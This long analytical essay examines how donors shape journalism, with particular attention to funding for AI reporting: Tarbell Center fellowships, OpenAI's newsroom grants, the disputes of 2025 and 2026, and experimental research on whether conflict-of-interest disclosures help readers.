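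IRIN's output nearly doubled, from 38 items in December to 73 in March, although its budget and staff had shrunk. The average item fell from 1,329 words in December to 888 in January. Jynwel had not directly asked for these changes, and its representatives had no contact with the journalists, suggested no stories and saw no drafts. But it wanted IRIN to be visible and required it to aim to earn at least a third of its budget from other sources within five years. The staff also wanted new sources of income so that they would depend less on one donor. These pressures led IRIN to pursue a larger audience.

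The coverage did not become friendlier to business, although some critics of philanthropy would have predicted that it would. Business representatives made up no more than 2% of the sources in any month. Investigations and campaigning articles rose from 4% to 6.5% of the output, and most journalists thought they had become more critical. One journalist said they worried less about offending the UN's member states "because they're not our member states any more".

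The study can't isolate the effect of donor money. It compares one funder with another, not a funded newsroom with an unfunded one, and covers only two months under the UN. One of the worrying changes, a temporary fall in the share of items that quoted local citizens, began in December, before Jynwel's money arrived. New managers' targets and staff cuts could explain other changes. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing, over time, newsrooms that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed them.

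IRIN's funding did show that a donor can cause a crisis at a news organization without trying to influence its articles. News reports were accusing Low of helping to misappropriate money from a Malaysian state fund, and in late 2015 the think tank that handled IRIN's finances refused to pass on any more of his foundation's money. IRIN survived on a much smaller budget.

Politics can put donors under pressure too. The Objective (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance pledged to crack down on "radical left lunatics" and named the Ford and Open Society foundations as targets. Some journalism funders have since changed the language on their websites, though one of them, the Pivot Fund, says it has not changed what it supports. Outlets with several unrelated funders are better protected from such pressure, but Poynter reported in April 2026 that most nonprofit newsrooms still get much of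 their money from philanthropy.

### Advertisers, general grants and neglected subjects

Defenders of donor funding reply that all news money comes from somebody. Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News told CJR that people once said the same things about advertisers. Research in Canada gives this some support. None of the surveyed reporters whose jobs depended on a government grant programme could name a story they had been unable to pursue or had to reframe, although about two thirds worried about how the grants looked. Mercer Island Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news* says that advertisers were a greater risk, and that some smaller papers had put pressure on reporters as a result. However, a government programme for local reporting is quite different from a donor with a cause.

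As Lincoln explains, advertisers pay to reach customers and support journalism almost by accident, while foundations pay for journalism because of its effects on society. A car dealer typically wants a newspaper to leave out one story about car dealers, whereas a health foundation wants it to add many stories about health. Leaving out the story does more to mislead readers about that dealer, but adding the health stories does more to change the overall mix of news. A newspaper with hundreds of advertisers could also risk offending one of them more easily than a nonprofit with three main donors can.

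Philanthropy Roundtable's *Getting Behind the Media* accuses newsrooms of a double standard. NPR's policy manual treated General Motors' economic interest in a subject as a perceived conflict even if the company did not interfere. Yet newsrooms were growing more comfortable with foundations with their own agendas. This is a good argument for judging corporate and foundation funders by the same rules, but it is not a good argument for trusting either.

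Defenders also point out that donors can give general support, which newsrooms may spend as they like. This should let editors choose what to cover, and one in ten nonprofit newsrooms would accept money from a funder active on an issue only if it was general support. But project money is more common. In the NORC survey, 57% of funders had given unrestricted grants in the previous year, and 77% had given project grants. In international news, general support came mainly from the few foundations that valued a free press for its own sake.

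General support also gives editors less freedom at an outlet that covers only one subject. A city newspaper could spend an unrestricted grant on covering anything from schools to sport, but Transformer will spend it on covering AI. The grant gives its editors more freedom over which AI stories to pursue, but the donor has still chosen the subject. Of the nonprofit newsrooms surveyed, 37% focus on a single topic or a group of related ones. Jynwel's money paid IRIN's general operating costs, but it came with demands about income and visibility that affected IRIN's journalism.

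The best argument for topic grants is that some subjects would otherwise get very little coverage. Foreign reporting is expensive and rarely attracts much advertising, and very few of the outlets in the 2019 study would have survived without foundations. Investigative journalism has similar problems. Having reporters on modern slavery whose donor opposes it is plainly better than having none. But donors don't choose subjects simply because others neglect them; press freedom also needed money and received less.

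### When most donors share an outlook

If donors disagree with one another, one may pay for coverage of subjects that another overlooks. This is less likely when most of the money for specialist reporting comes from people with the same outlook. Their money can then shift the balance of coverage even if every article is accurate and no donor sees a draft. Suppose newspapers publish 30 articles a year about advanced AI, half on its dangers and half on its benefits. Worried donors then pay for two more reporters, who each write ten articles about dangers. The share of articles about dangers rises from 50% to 70%, or 35 out of 50.

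A firewall would not change these numbers, because it applies after the donors have decided which reporters to pay for. The numbers also don't show that the new balance is worse. Commercial newsrooms might have been ignoring real dangers, in which case the donors corrected a mistake. A reader can't tell from the funding alone whether that happened, and she should not take the growing number of articles as evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

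Shared funding also makes it more likely that every specialist outlet will miss the same story. If five newsrooms each had a 40% chance of investigating whether a popular AI safety test works, and they decided independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would investigate. If all five followed the same donors' priorities so closely that they either all investigated or all passed, that chance would be 40%.

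The evidence for these routes comes mostly from subjects such as global health, so their strength in AI reporting is uncertain. AI also has wealthy funders on several sides. The Tarbell Center pays for reporters, for example, while OpenAI pays for newsroom tools. But if donors worried about AI risk dominate specialist coverage of it, the stories most likely to be missing are about warnings that proved wrong, safety research that achieved little, or rules that did more harm than good, rather than stories that embarrass AI companies. General newspapers could still report the missing stories, but they have fewer people who know the subject well enough to find them.

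## The dispute over who pays for reporting on AI risk

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters to cover AI and pays for them to work in general newsrooms, which are short of such specialists. Its critics think donors who fear AI are buying alarming coverage this way. Many critics in this dispute argued from the source of the money alone, without showing that a story contained an error or that the people behind it had a conflict of interest, such as income from someone in the story. Since 2025 the two sides have found real conflicts of interest in each other's funding but have said very little about errors.

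### Tarbell's fellows and its donors

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022. Its fellows spend three months on a full-time remote course and then nine months as reporters in a newsroom, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Both Tarbell and the newsrooms interview candidates. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell's salaries now start at $75,000, so 16 fellows would cost at least $1.2 million a year.

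Crosson says Tarbell has one firewall between its donors and its work, and another between itself and the newsrooms. It also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

Published figures for Coefficient Giving's funding of Tarbell differ by a factor of about five. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a public database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of this (89%), and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million (8%). But *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Fox News put Coefficient Giving's total at just over $4.7 million.

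The lower figure is probably out of date. Manifund counts five grants from Coefficient Giving, and a total that left out the latest one could be far lower. In October 2026, Tarbell also promised $10 million in new grants, which it could hardly have done if its main funder had given it less than half that amount since 2022.

Manifund's total is probably slightly too low, because Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several donors who are not among Manifund's 11, such as ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Their gifts are unlikely to change Coefficient Giving's share much, since even another $1 million would only lower it from 89% to 86%.

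The database lists several small gifts to Tarbell under "advocacy". That label is Manifund's, and Tarbell says its purpose is to support independent journalism. Still, the label gives some support to the suspicion that people in AI safety see reporters as a way to spread their message.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute had funded Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about this, and NBC added a disclosure to the story without drawing attention to it, as Tani (2025) reported for Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

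The conflict of interest was real but small. Manifund lists one grant of $150,000 from the institute, about 0.6% of all the money it records. The share was larger when the story came out, since some other grants came later. The fellow worked under NBC's editors, and OpenAI does not seem to have alleged that anyone at the institute influenced the story. Still, the story was partly about OpenAI's treatment of the institute, and its first readers could not have known that the institute had helped fund the reporter's fellowship.

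According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for NBC's reporting rather than to the reporting itself. This is fairly good evidence that the main facts were right, though weaker evidence that the story was fair. OpenAI knew what legal demands it had made, and if NBC had got them wrong, OpenAI could have asked for a correction, which would have embarrassed NBC more than a note about funding.

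Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. A media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy. These are reasonable replies to anyone who thinks the funding makes the story false, but they don't answer the complaint that NBC should have disclosed the funding. NBC apparently thought that complaint had some merit, or at least that adding a note was the easiest way to end the dispute.

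Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, replied that it has no involvement in coverage decisions. She was previously executive editor of Time, where four Tarbell fellows have worked. She also said Coefficient Giving's view that AI has enormous potential but could pose unprecedented risks is common sense. Many people share that view, but a donor with a popular view can still affect which stories reporters cover.

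### Criticism of the fellowship as a whole

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, tried to show that the fellowship had skewed a year of coverage. Its *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, in which AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. The fellows also wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and data centres' energy use.

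Few of these subjects have much to do with human extinction. The Examiner argues that bad news about AI often suits effective altruists, whose movement many of Tarbell's donors come from. By that standard, almost any critical story about AI would count as evidence of the donors' influence.

The review gives no figures on how often each subject appeared, and it doesn't compare the fellows with anyone else. Safety and regulation are major parts of the AI beat, so reporters without a fellowship write about them too. A better test would compare fellows with colleagues who cover AI for the same newsrooms. If half of the colleagues' stories were about dangers, a researcher would need nearly 400 stories from each group to detect a ten-point difference reliably. Sixteen fellows would reach that number with 24 stories each. Even then, a difference might only mean that reporters already worried about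 AI are more likely to apply for the fellowship.

The Examiner's argument about jobs is more convincing. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary Tarbell paid. Donor money gave NBC an AI reporter while it was cutting other staff. Studies of other donor-funded newsrooms have found the same kind of influence.

Coefficient Giving also funds journalism directly. The Examiner notes that the funder gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, for coverage of abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument then ran pieces critical of AI companies, including a favourable review of a book arguing that the companies risk destroying humanity. These pieces are weak evidence of influence, because the grant was for other subjects and most opinion magazines published something about AI that year.

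The Examiner alleges no factual error in any fellow's work, and it acknowledges that their stories go through the same fact-checking as their outlets' other stories. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that Tarbell journalists who had contacted him made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. But he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he is hardly neutral, and some fellows have therefore consulted an expert who supports the organisation that pays them. Tarbell's rule is to name anyone who gives more than $10,000, which does not cover a gift of exactly that amount, although Manifund lists it publicly.

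Tani thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops. Some of their stories were positive about AI, and others criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He nevertheless advised editors to think twice about taking on journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media is so low. This concern about credibility would apply even if every story were accurate. Semafor itself had taken a fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of their work. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

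### Tarbell's $10 million fund

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $730,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team and to "Machine Gods", the video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. Over the previous four years, Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in grants, none larger than $20,000, according to Abu-Fadel. That figure evidently excludes the fellows' salaries. The new grants will mostly be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few could reach several million.

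A $480,000 grant can make a newsroom more dependent on Tarbell than a fellowship does. A large newsroom can lose one fellow and carry on much as before, but a new twice-weekly show with such a grant might find it harder to continue without a renewal, even if Tarbell never comments on an episode.

Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists the fund's priorities, which include accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, Chinese AI and the effects on jobs. They also include AI's "transformative potential", so newsrooms can propose stories that aren't about danger. But the priorities don't explicitly include the political influence of donors who worry about AI. Abu-Fadel describes the political priority as the influence of AI companies and the groups aligned with them. A newsroom could still propose an investigation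 of Coefficient Giving's influence in Washington as a story about lobbying, and Tarbell's response would be better evidence of its independence than any policy statement.

Roose told Semafor that Newton had previously worked with Tarbell through Newton's newsletter, Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. Newton's experience is some evidence of editorial independence, but someone who has just received a grant has an obvious reason to speak well of the donor.

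### OpenAI's money

OpenAI has given newsrooms far more than the $150,000 that the Future of Life Institute gave Tarbell. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) estimates that the company has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, not counting some large one-off gifts. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Anthropic had not begun funding newsrooms by October 2026.

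The total is close to Manifund's $26 million for Tarbell, but Tofel counts money that newsrooms have received, while Manifund counts money that Tarbell has received, some of which it has presumably not yet spent.

Much of OpenAI's money reaches newsrooms through other organisations. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project $5 million and a further $5 million in credits for its technology. The deal led to grants for 31 newsrooms. OpenAI has since promised another $5 million and $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. OpenAI and Microsoft also fund a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, which started with five metropolitan news organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The Seattle Times planned to use AI in its advertising business, and the Minnesota Star Tribune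 planned to try out AI summaries, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches 10 million AI news program* (2024).

OpenAI's grants, unlike Tarbell's, mostly pay for newsrooms to use AI rather than to report on it, so they don't directly add stories about its benefits. But they give editors a reason not to offend a company they have to cover, and they may make journalists depend on its products. Tofel trusts editors to stay independent, though he warns that the temptation grows with the size of the grants. He doesn't name any newsroom that has softened a story, so the evidence that OpenAI's money distorts coverage is no better than the evidence that Tarbell's does.

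However, OpenAI's conflict of interest is more direct. OpenAI sells the technology, is often in the news and is defending copyright lawsuits brought by newspapers. Coefficient Giving's only financial link to the industry is its founder's investment in Anthropic. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the partnerships serve the company's mission because they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Tofel thinks the partnerships are probably marketing and may be intended to weaken support for regulation. He adds that OpenAI spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest. Both Lenfest and the American Journalism Project have hired Tofel as a consultant, which makes his criticism of their funder a little more persuasive.

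The rule that OpenAI wanted NBC to follow would also apply to OpenAI's own grants. Tofel says a newsroom using AI companies' money to build tools should name the company as well as the intermediary. By the same reasoning, NBC needed to name the Future of Life Institute as well as Tarbell. Axios followed this practice below its story on the American Journalism Project, disclosing that OpenAI was helping to pay for the outlet's expansion into several cities.

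Tofel worries less about individual donors who grew rich from AI, partly because there will be many of them with different motives. Journalism in general may end up with that variety of donors, but Tarbell still gets almost 90% of its money from one funder.

### The attacks of September 2026

The dispute became much more intense after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. His posts drew 173 million views, and weeks of news coverage of AI risks followed. Opponents responded partly by attacking AI safety groups over their funding.

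In a post on X, Bass (2026) described these groups as an "Anthropic Network". Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic now belongs to his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass says the investment has grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that this wealth supports both Tarbell and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He argues that both would lose their funding if Anthropic failed, while its success provides more money to publicise the dangers of AI and build the organisations that would regulate it. He concludes that neither can be trusted to assess Anthropic or AI independently.

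Bass is right that a richer donor can pay for more warnings even if AI has not become more dangerous, and that organisations with the same funder are not fully independent of each other.

Bass's conclusion goes much further than this. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so it isn't obvious that his grantees would lose their funding if Anthropic failed. Bass also says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but he describes a grant from an Anthropic shareholder. If Tarbell's fellows were protecting Anthropic, we would expect them to avoid critical stories about it, but Tani found that some had written such stories. Bass's post doesn't identify an error in any article that Tarbell supported.

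Other attacks used similar reasoning. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) returned to the subject for the Washington Examiner three days after Bass's post. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* priced each of the fellows' stories and stressed that Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor. A story's price is not evidence of whether it is true, but being labeled partisan could still damage Tarbell's credibility with Republicans, as the experiments on endorsements suggest.

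In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston then investigated who was behind the attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, which he sorted into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine became much more common just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry supports.

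Model Republic has commitments of its own. Johnston writes as a defender of AI safety groups and thinks their opponents have "less-than-pure motivations". He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. He also reports that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

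Johnston's analysis shows that people with an interest in avoiding regulation helped to spread the attacks. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated them, because everyone was reacting to the same event and a sudden rise in posts would be likely even without planning. He also found the accounts by searching for the attacks rather than by taking a representative sample of critics, so his data can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. And a venture capitalist's financial interest doesn't make him wrong about who funds Tarbell, just as Moskovitz's shares don't make a fellow wrong about OpenAI.

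### Two complaints in November 2026

The New York Times faced a complaint like the one about NBC after it hired Jasmine Sun to write a newsletter on AI. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, lists Sun as a past resident in its *Reporters in Residence Program*. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, an advertisement for the programme, offers residents a $50,000 package over six months and full editorial independence. 凤凰网, summarising an article on the American site ZeroHedge, reported that Omidyar Network also owned shares in Anthropic. On the day Anthropic set the price for its first public sale of shares, the Times published an essay by Sun that discussed what Anthropic's employees believe but did not mention her residency.

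Crosson replied that Tarbell, which had also supported Sun, had not paid for the essay. Tarbell had funded a story about data centres in August, and that story disclosed the grant. Omidyar Network said its residents have complete editorial independence. ZeroHedge's article included no response from the Times. 凤凰网 noted that there was no direct evidence that any investor had interfered with the essay.

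If the account of the shares is right, this conflict of interest was more direct than NBC's, because Sun herself had recently received money from a shareholder of the company she was writing about. The essay also came out in a week when that company's reputation could affect its share price. A sentence of disclosure would have let readers judge for themselves. But the residency had ended months earlier, and the programme favours subjects such as market concentration and workers' power, which seldom lead to flattering stories about AI companies.

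Some critics described the connection inaccurately. The headline of Strom's *NYTimes* (2026), on the conservative site HotAir, refers to "Anthropic funding" behind the new writer. Omidyar Network had bought shares in Anthropic and separately supported Sun, but neither payment went from Anthropic to Sun.

The ZeroHedge article also mentioned Transformer because its editor, Hashim, had called on Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to step down. In *Jensen Huang should resign* (Hashim, 2026), published on 9 November, Hashim argued that Huang appeared to have misled investors and the public. In October Huang had described his dealings with an executive at an Nvidia customer as "completely normal", but he later admitted to an affair, widely thought to be with her. Hashim also cited Nvidia's own rules on conflicts of interest. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation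 three days after the column, as Patience (2026) notes in *No Leather Jacket Required*, though 凤凰网 reports that the board reappointed him on 23 November.

Readers can check Hashim's argument without knowing who funds Transformer, because it relies on public statements and a published code of conduct. It is also unclear how an investor in Anthropic would gain from Huang's departure. But the column shows how far Transformer's editor will go beyond the publication's stated view.

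### What a funding tie can tell a reader

All of Tarbell's fellows have the same main funder, so knowing the funder can't help a reader tell the fellows' accurate stories from their inaccurate ones. To learn anything from the funding, she would need to know whether fellows make more mistakes than other reporters. If 10% of fellows' stories contained a serious error, compared with 5% of their colleagues', she would have good reason to trust the fellows less. If both rates were 10%, knowing who funded a reporter wouldn't help her judge accuracy. The critics have published neither error rate.

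Knowing about a conflict of interest in a particular story is more useful to a reader, because she then knows which claims to check first. In the NBC story, those would be the claims that helped the Future of Life Institute. She could check them against the legal documents or OpenAI's own account of what it had demanded. If they held up, she could believe them as firmly as if a reporter with no tie to the institute had made them. She might still wonder why NBC had covered this dispute and not another.

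Judging a newspaper by its funding alone can also lead to contradictory conclusions. The Seattle Times is in the Lenfest programme that OpenAI helps to fund, and it is also a partner newsroom of the Tarbell Center. A reader who considered only its funding would expect it to be both too kind to OpenAI and too alarmed about AI. She would have to read its stories to find out whether either is true.

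## What disclosure does to readers and to writers

OpenAI wanted NBC News to disclose who had funded a reporter, and critics of OpenAI's own grants want newsrooms to disclose them. Disclosure is a popular remedy partly because it doesn't require anyone to give up funding. But in experiments, disclosure has sometimes made advisers more biased or people more likely to follow bad advice, and many news readers don't notice it.

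### Six jars of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the experiment that made disclosure look risky. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students each played one of two roles. "Estimators" guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds from three feet away. "Advisers", who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, sent the estimators written suggestions.

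Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they missed by more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they had an incentive to help. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, from $1 for an overestimate of between 50 cents and a dollar to $5.50 for one of more than $5. In one version, the estimator could read about this arrangement in a bold, underlined note beneath the adviser's suggestion, while in another the estimator didn't know about it.

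| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators seem to have become more suspicious, since the gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew by about $2.50. That was too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so estimators made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically significant, but the changes in pay narrowly miss the usual threshold.

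The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess from estimators who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. People tended to underestimate the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, and the exaggerated suggestions happened to pull the average guess up toward the true value. Disclosure still made individual guesses less accurate, probably because some estimators ignored the warning and others overreacted to it. Cain also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. By that standard the guesses were too high, and disclosure again made them worse. People who learn of a conflict may correct too little on average, but they also don't know how much to correct.

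A second experiment, with 261 people, removed this problem by using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which advisers could judge fairly well. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time, estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice significantly more, which helped them, but they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about it (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

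### Permission to exaggerate

Advisers may exaggerate after a disclosure because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations. Many advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down, apparently fearing that people would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants thought deliberately misleading advice was less unethical if a disclosure came first.

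A reporter at an outlet with a stated view may choose stronger words if she expects sceptics to discount her warnings. She may also feel free to leave out an AI company's best argument, since readers know where her outlet stands.

Journalists have more to lose than the advisers in the coin experiment, who were anonymous and whose suggestions the researchers shuffled in every round. Other researchers later found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. The advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. In ordinary life, biased advisers often have good intentions, and even those who don't can usually claim them.

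This reply is convincing for forecasts about AI, because nobody can show that an editor who wrote "a 10% chance of catastrophe" knew better. It is less convincing for reports of incidents, where the company involved may have records that contradict the story. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

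Disclosure's effect on writers may depend on what they think their job is. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the client should come first and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. By analogy, disclosure might make reporters more careful in a newsroom that puts readers first, but not in one that puts the cause first. Cain and Banker object that Sah's evidence concerns deliberate lying. An editor who sincerely overestimates the dangers of AI isn't lying, so a reminder to be honest would do little to correct her.

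Disclosure may help mainly by changing what a newsroom does before anyone writes a story. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures have worked, the benefits have come more from how the disclosing organisations responded than from how readers did. A newsroom that must name its donors may turn down a donor it would be embarrassed to name.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

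Knowing about an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh for an experiment with two dice that offered different prizes. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred die A. Some advisers could win a prize of their own only if the person they advised chose die B. When these advisers recommended B, 53% of people followed the advice if the adviser kept quiet about this interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it.

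People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about saying no. The same researchers saw a similar effect when a man offered ferry passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery that paid less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it. Refusing after he had mentioned the bonus could look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that this discomfort persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but diminished when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.

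People also felt less pressure when they could decide in private. Newsletter readers nearly always can, so the pressure should hardly affect them. It could affect a lawmaker who meets a campaigner in person and hears how much the lawmaker's signature would help.

### Disclosures that sound like credentials

A disclosure can make a source look more expert. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson showed young adults a blog post praising an apartment-hunting website. Readers trusted the blogger more when a note in large, bold type said the website had paid her for the review. They seem to have taken the payment as a sign that she knew the subject. The effect weakened when the researchers asked people to think about the note. Fewer than half of those who saw it could later recall it.

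Doctors who admit to a bias may benefit in the same way. In more than 250 recorded consultations about early prostate cancer, 71% of patients chose surgery if the surgeon had admitted to favouring it, compared with 26% of other patients. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the admission, because doctors who disclosed a bias also recommended their own treatment more strongly (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016, *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*). In a randomised experiment with an actor playing the surgeon, 74% chose surgery with the disclosure and 65% without it.

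Hashim's list of former jobs in AI safety could have a similar effect, since it shows that he has a view and that he knows the field. A hurried reader might notice only the experience. But the students who read about the aid worker Roger held his past against him, perhaps because it stood out enough to make them think about it.

People can also correct too much. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes a disclosure penalty, in which people may reject good advice because of a disclosed conflict of interest. Readers could likewise dismiss an accurate story about a dangerous model because of the grant that paid for it.

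### What news readers notice

News organisations have tested boxes that explain why and how they reported a story, and the results depend on whether readers see them. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reported on tests by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas with more than 1,200 people. On an invented news site, people who saw the box thought the organisation significantly more reliable. In their full analysis, however, the researchers found that this box had not improved overall credibility, while a more prominent one had improved it among readers of USA Today and The Tennessean.

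They then surveyed 321 readers of three newspapers owned by McClatchy, an American chain. Only 33.7% remembered the box when it was in the middle of the article, and 21.2% when it was at the bottom, according to Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020). The box made no significant difference to trust in the story, the reporter or the newspaper. Yet when people saw a box on its own, most said it would increase their trust.

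The McClatchy experiment was too small to show that explanations are useless. With about 107 readers for each version, it could reliably detect only average differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more. If a third of readers noticed the box and the rest were unaffected, the box would have had to change the opinions of those who noticed it by more than one standard deviation for the experiment to reliably detect an effect.

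Noticing a disclosure doesn't always change people's trust, either. *Designing for Trust* describes an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 90 people reading local news. Explanations drew more attention when they had no box or a high-contrast box around them. That attention sometimes affected how ethical the reporting seemed, but not how credible people found the outlet. In a hospital trial in Cleveland, 57% of patients who received a letter about their doctor's financial ties knew of them after the appointment, and they trusted the doctor as much as other patients did.

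The length of a disclosure may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested notes saying that a journalist had used AI. Articles scored 10.26 for trust with no note, 10.43 with a single line and 9.94 with a detailed explanation. The detailed note reduced trust only in lifestyle articles. Political articles scored between 10.57 and 10.70 in every version. The result suggests that a short note is the safer choice, although using AI to write differs from taking a donor's money.

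Labels that describe an outlet's funding have had little effect so far. In a survey experiment described by Poynter (2024), American adults found an article equally credible whether its label said it came from a nonprofit or a for-profit newsroom. The label also had no effect on whether they wanted to return. In 2022, *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* tested labels that marked Twitter accounts as state media. Fact-checking labels reduced belief in false claims, but the state media labels did not, apparently because people rarely noticed them.

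Nobody appears to have published a test of a label that names a philanthropic donor who has a view on the story's subject. A "nonprofit" label doesn't tell readers who paid or what the donor wants, and a government is a much more alarming backer than a foundation. The nearest evidence may be *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, which describes three experiments with about 105 people each. Participants read a scientific claim and then an objection from a source who did or didn't have a vested interest. The vested interest affected belief in the claim among students, but made little difference among online participants or members of the Australian public. If news readers respond like the last two groups, a donor's name alone may mean little to most of them.

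### Before the story or after a complaint

A disclosure that an outlet adds after a complaint reaches few of the people who have already read the story, and those it does reach may not fully revise their opinion. Cain's dissertation cites research showing that beliefs often survive after people learn that the evidence for them was worthless. In the studies of the sleeper effect, people who learned of a reason for doubt only after reading a message tended to forget it. Readers can take an outlet's funding into account while reading its claims only if the disclosure comes first.

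But an early warning may not be enough. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to questions such as the population of the United States. The suggestions were 50% too high or too low. Before answering, some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Others read that it was random. All of them were drawn strongly toward the suggested figure, and the warnings made no detectable difference. (The groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.)

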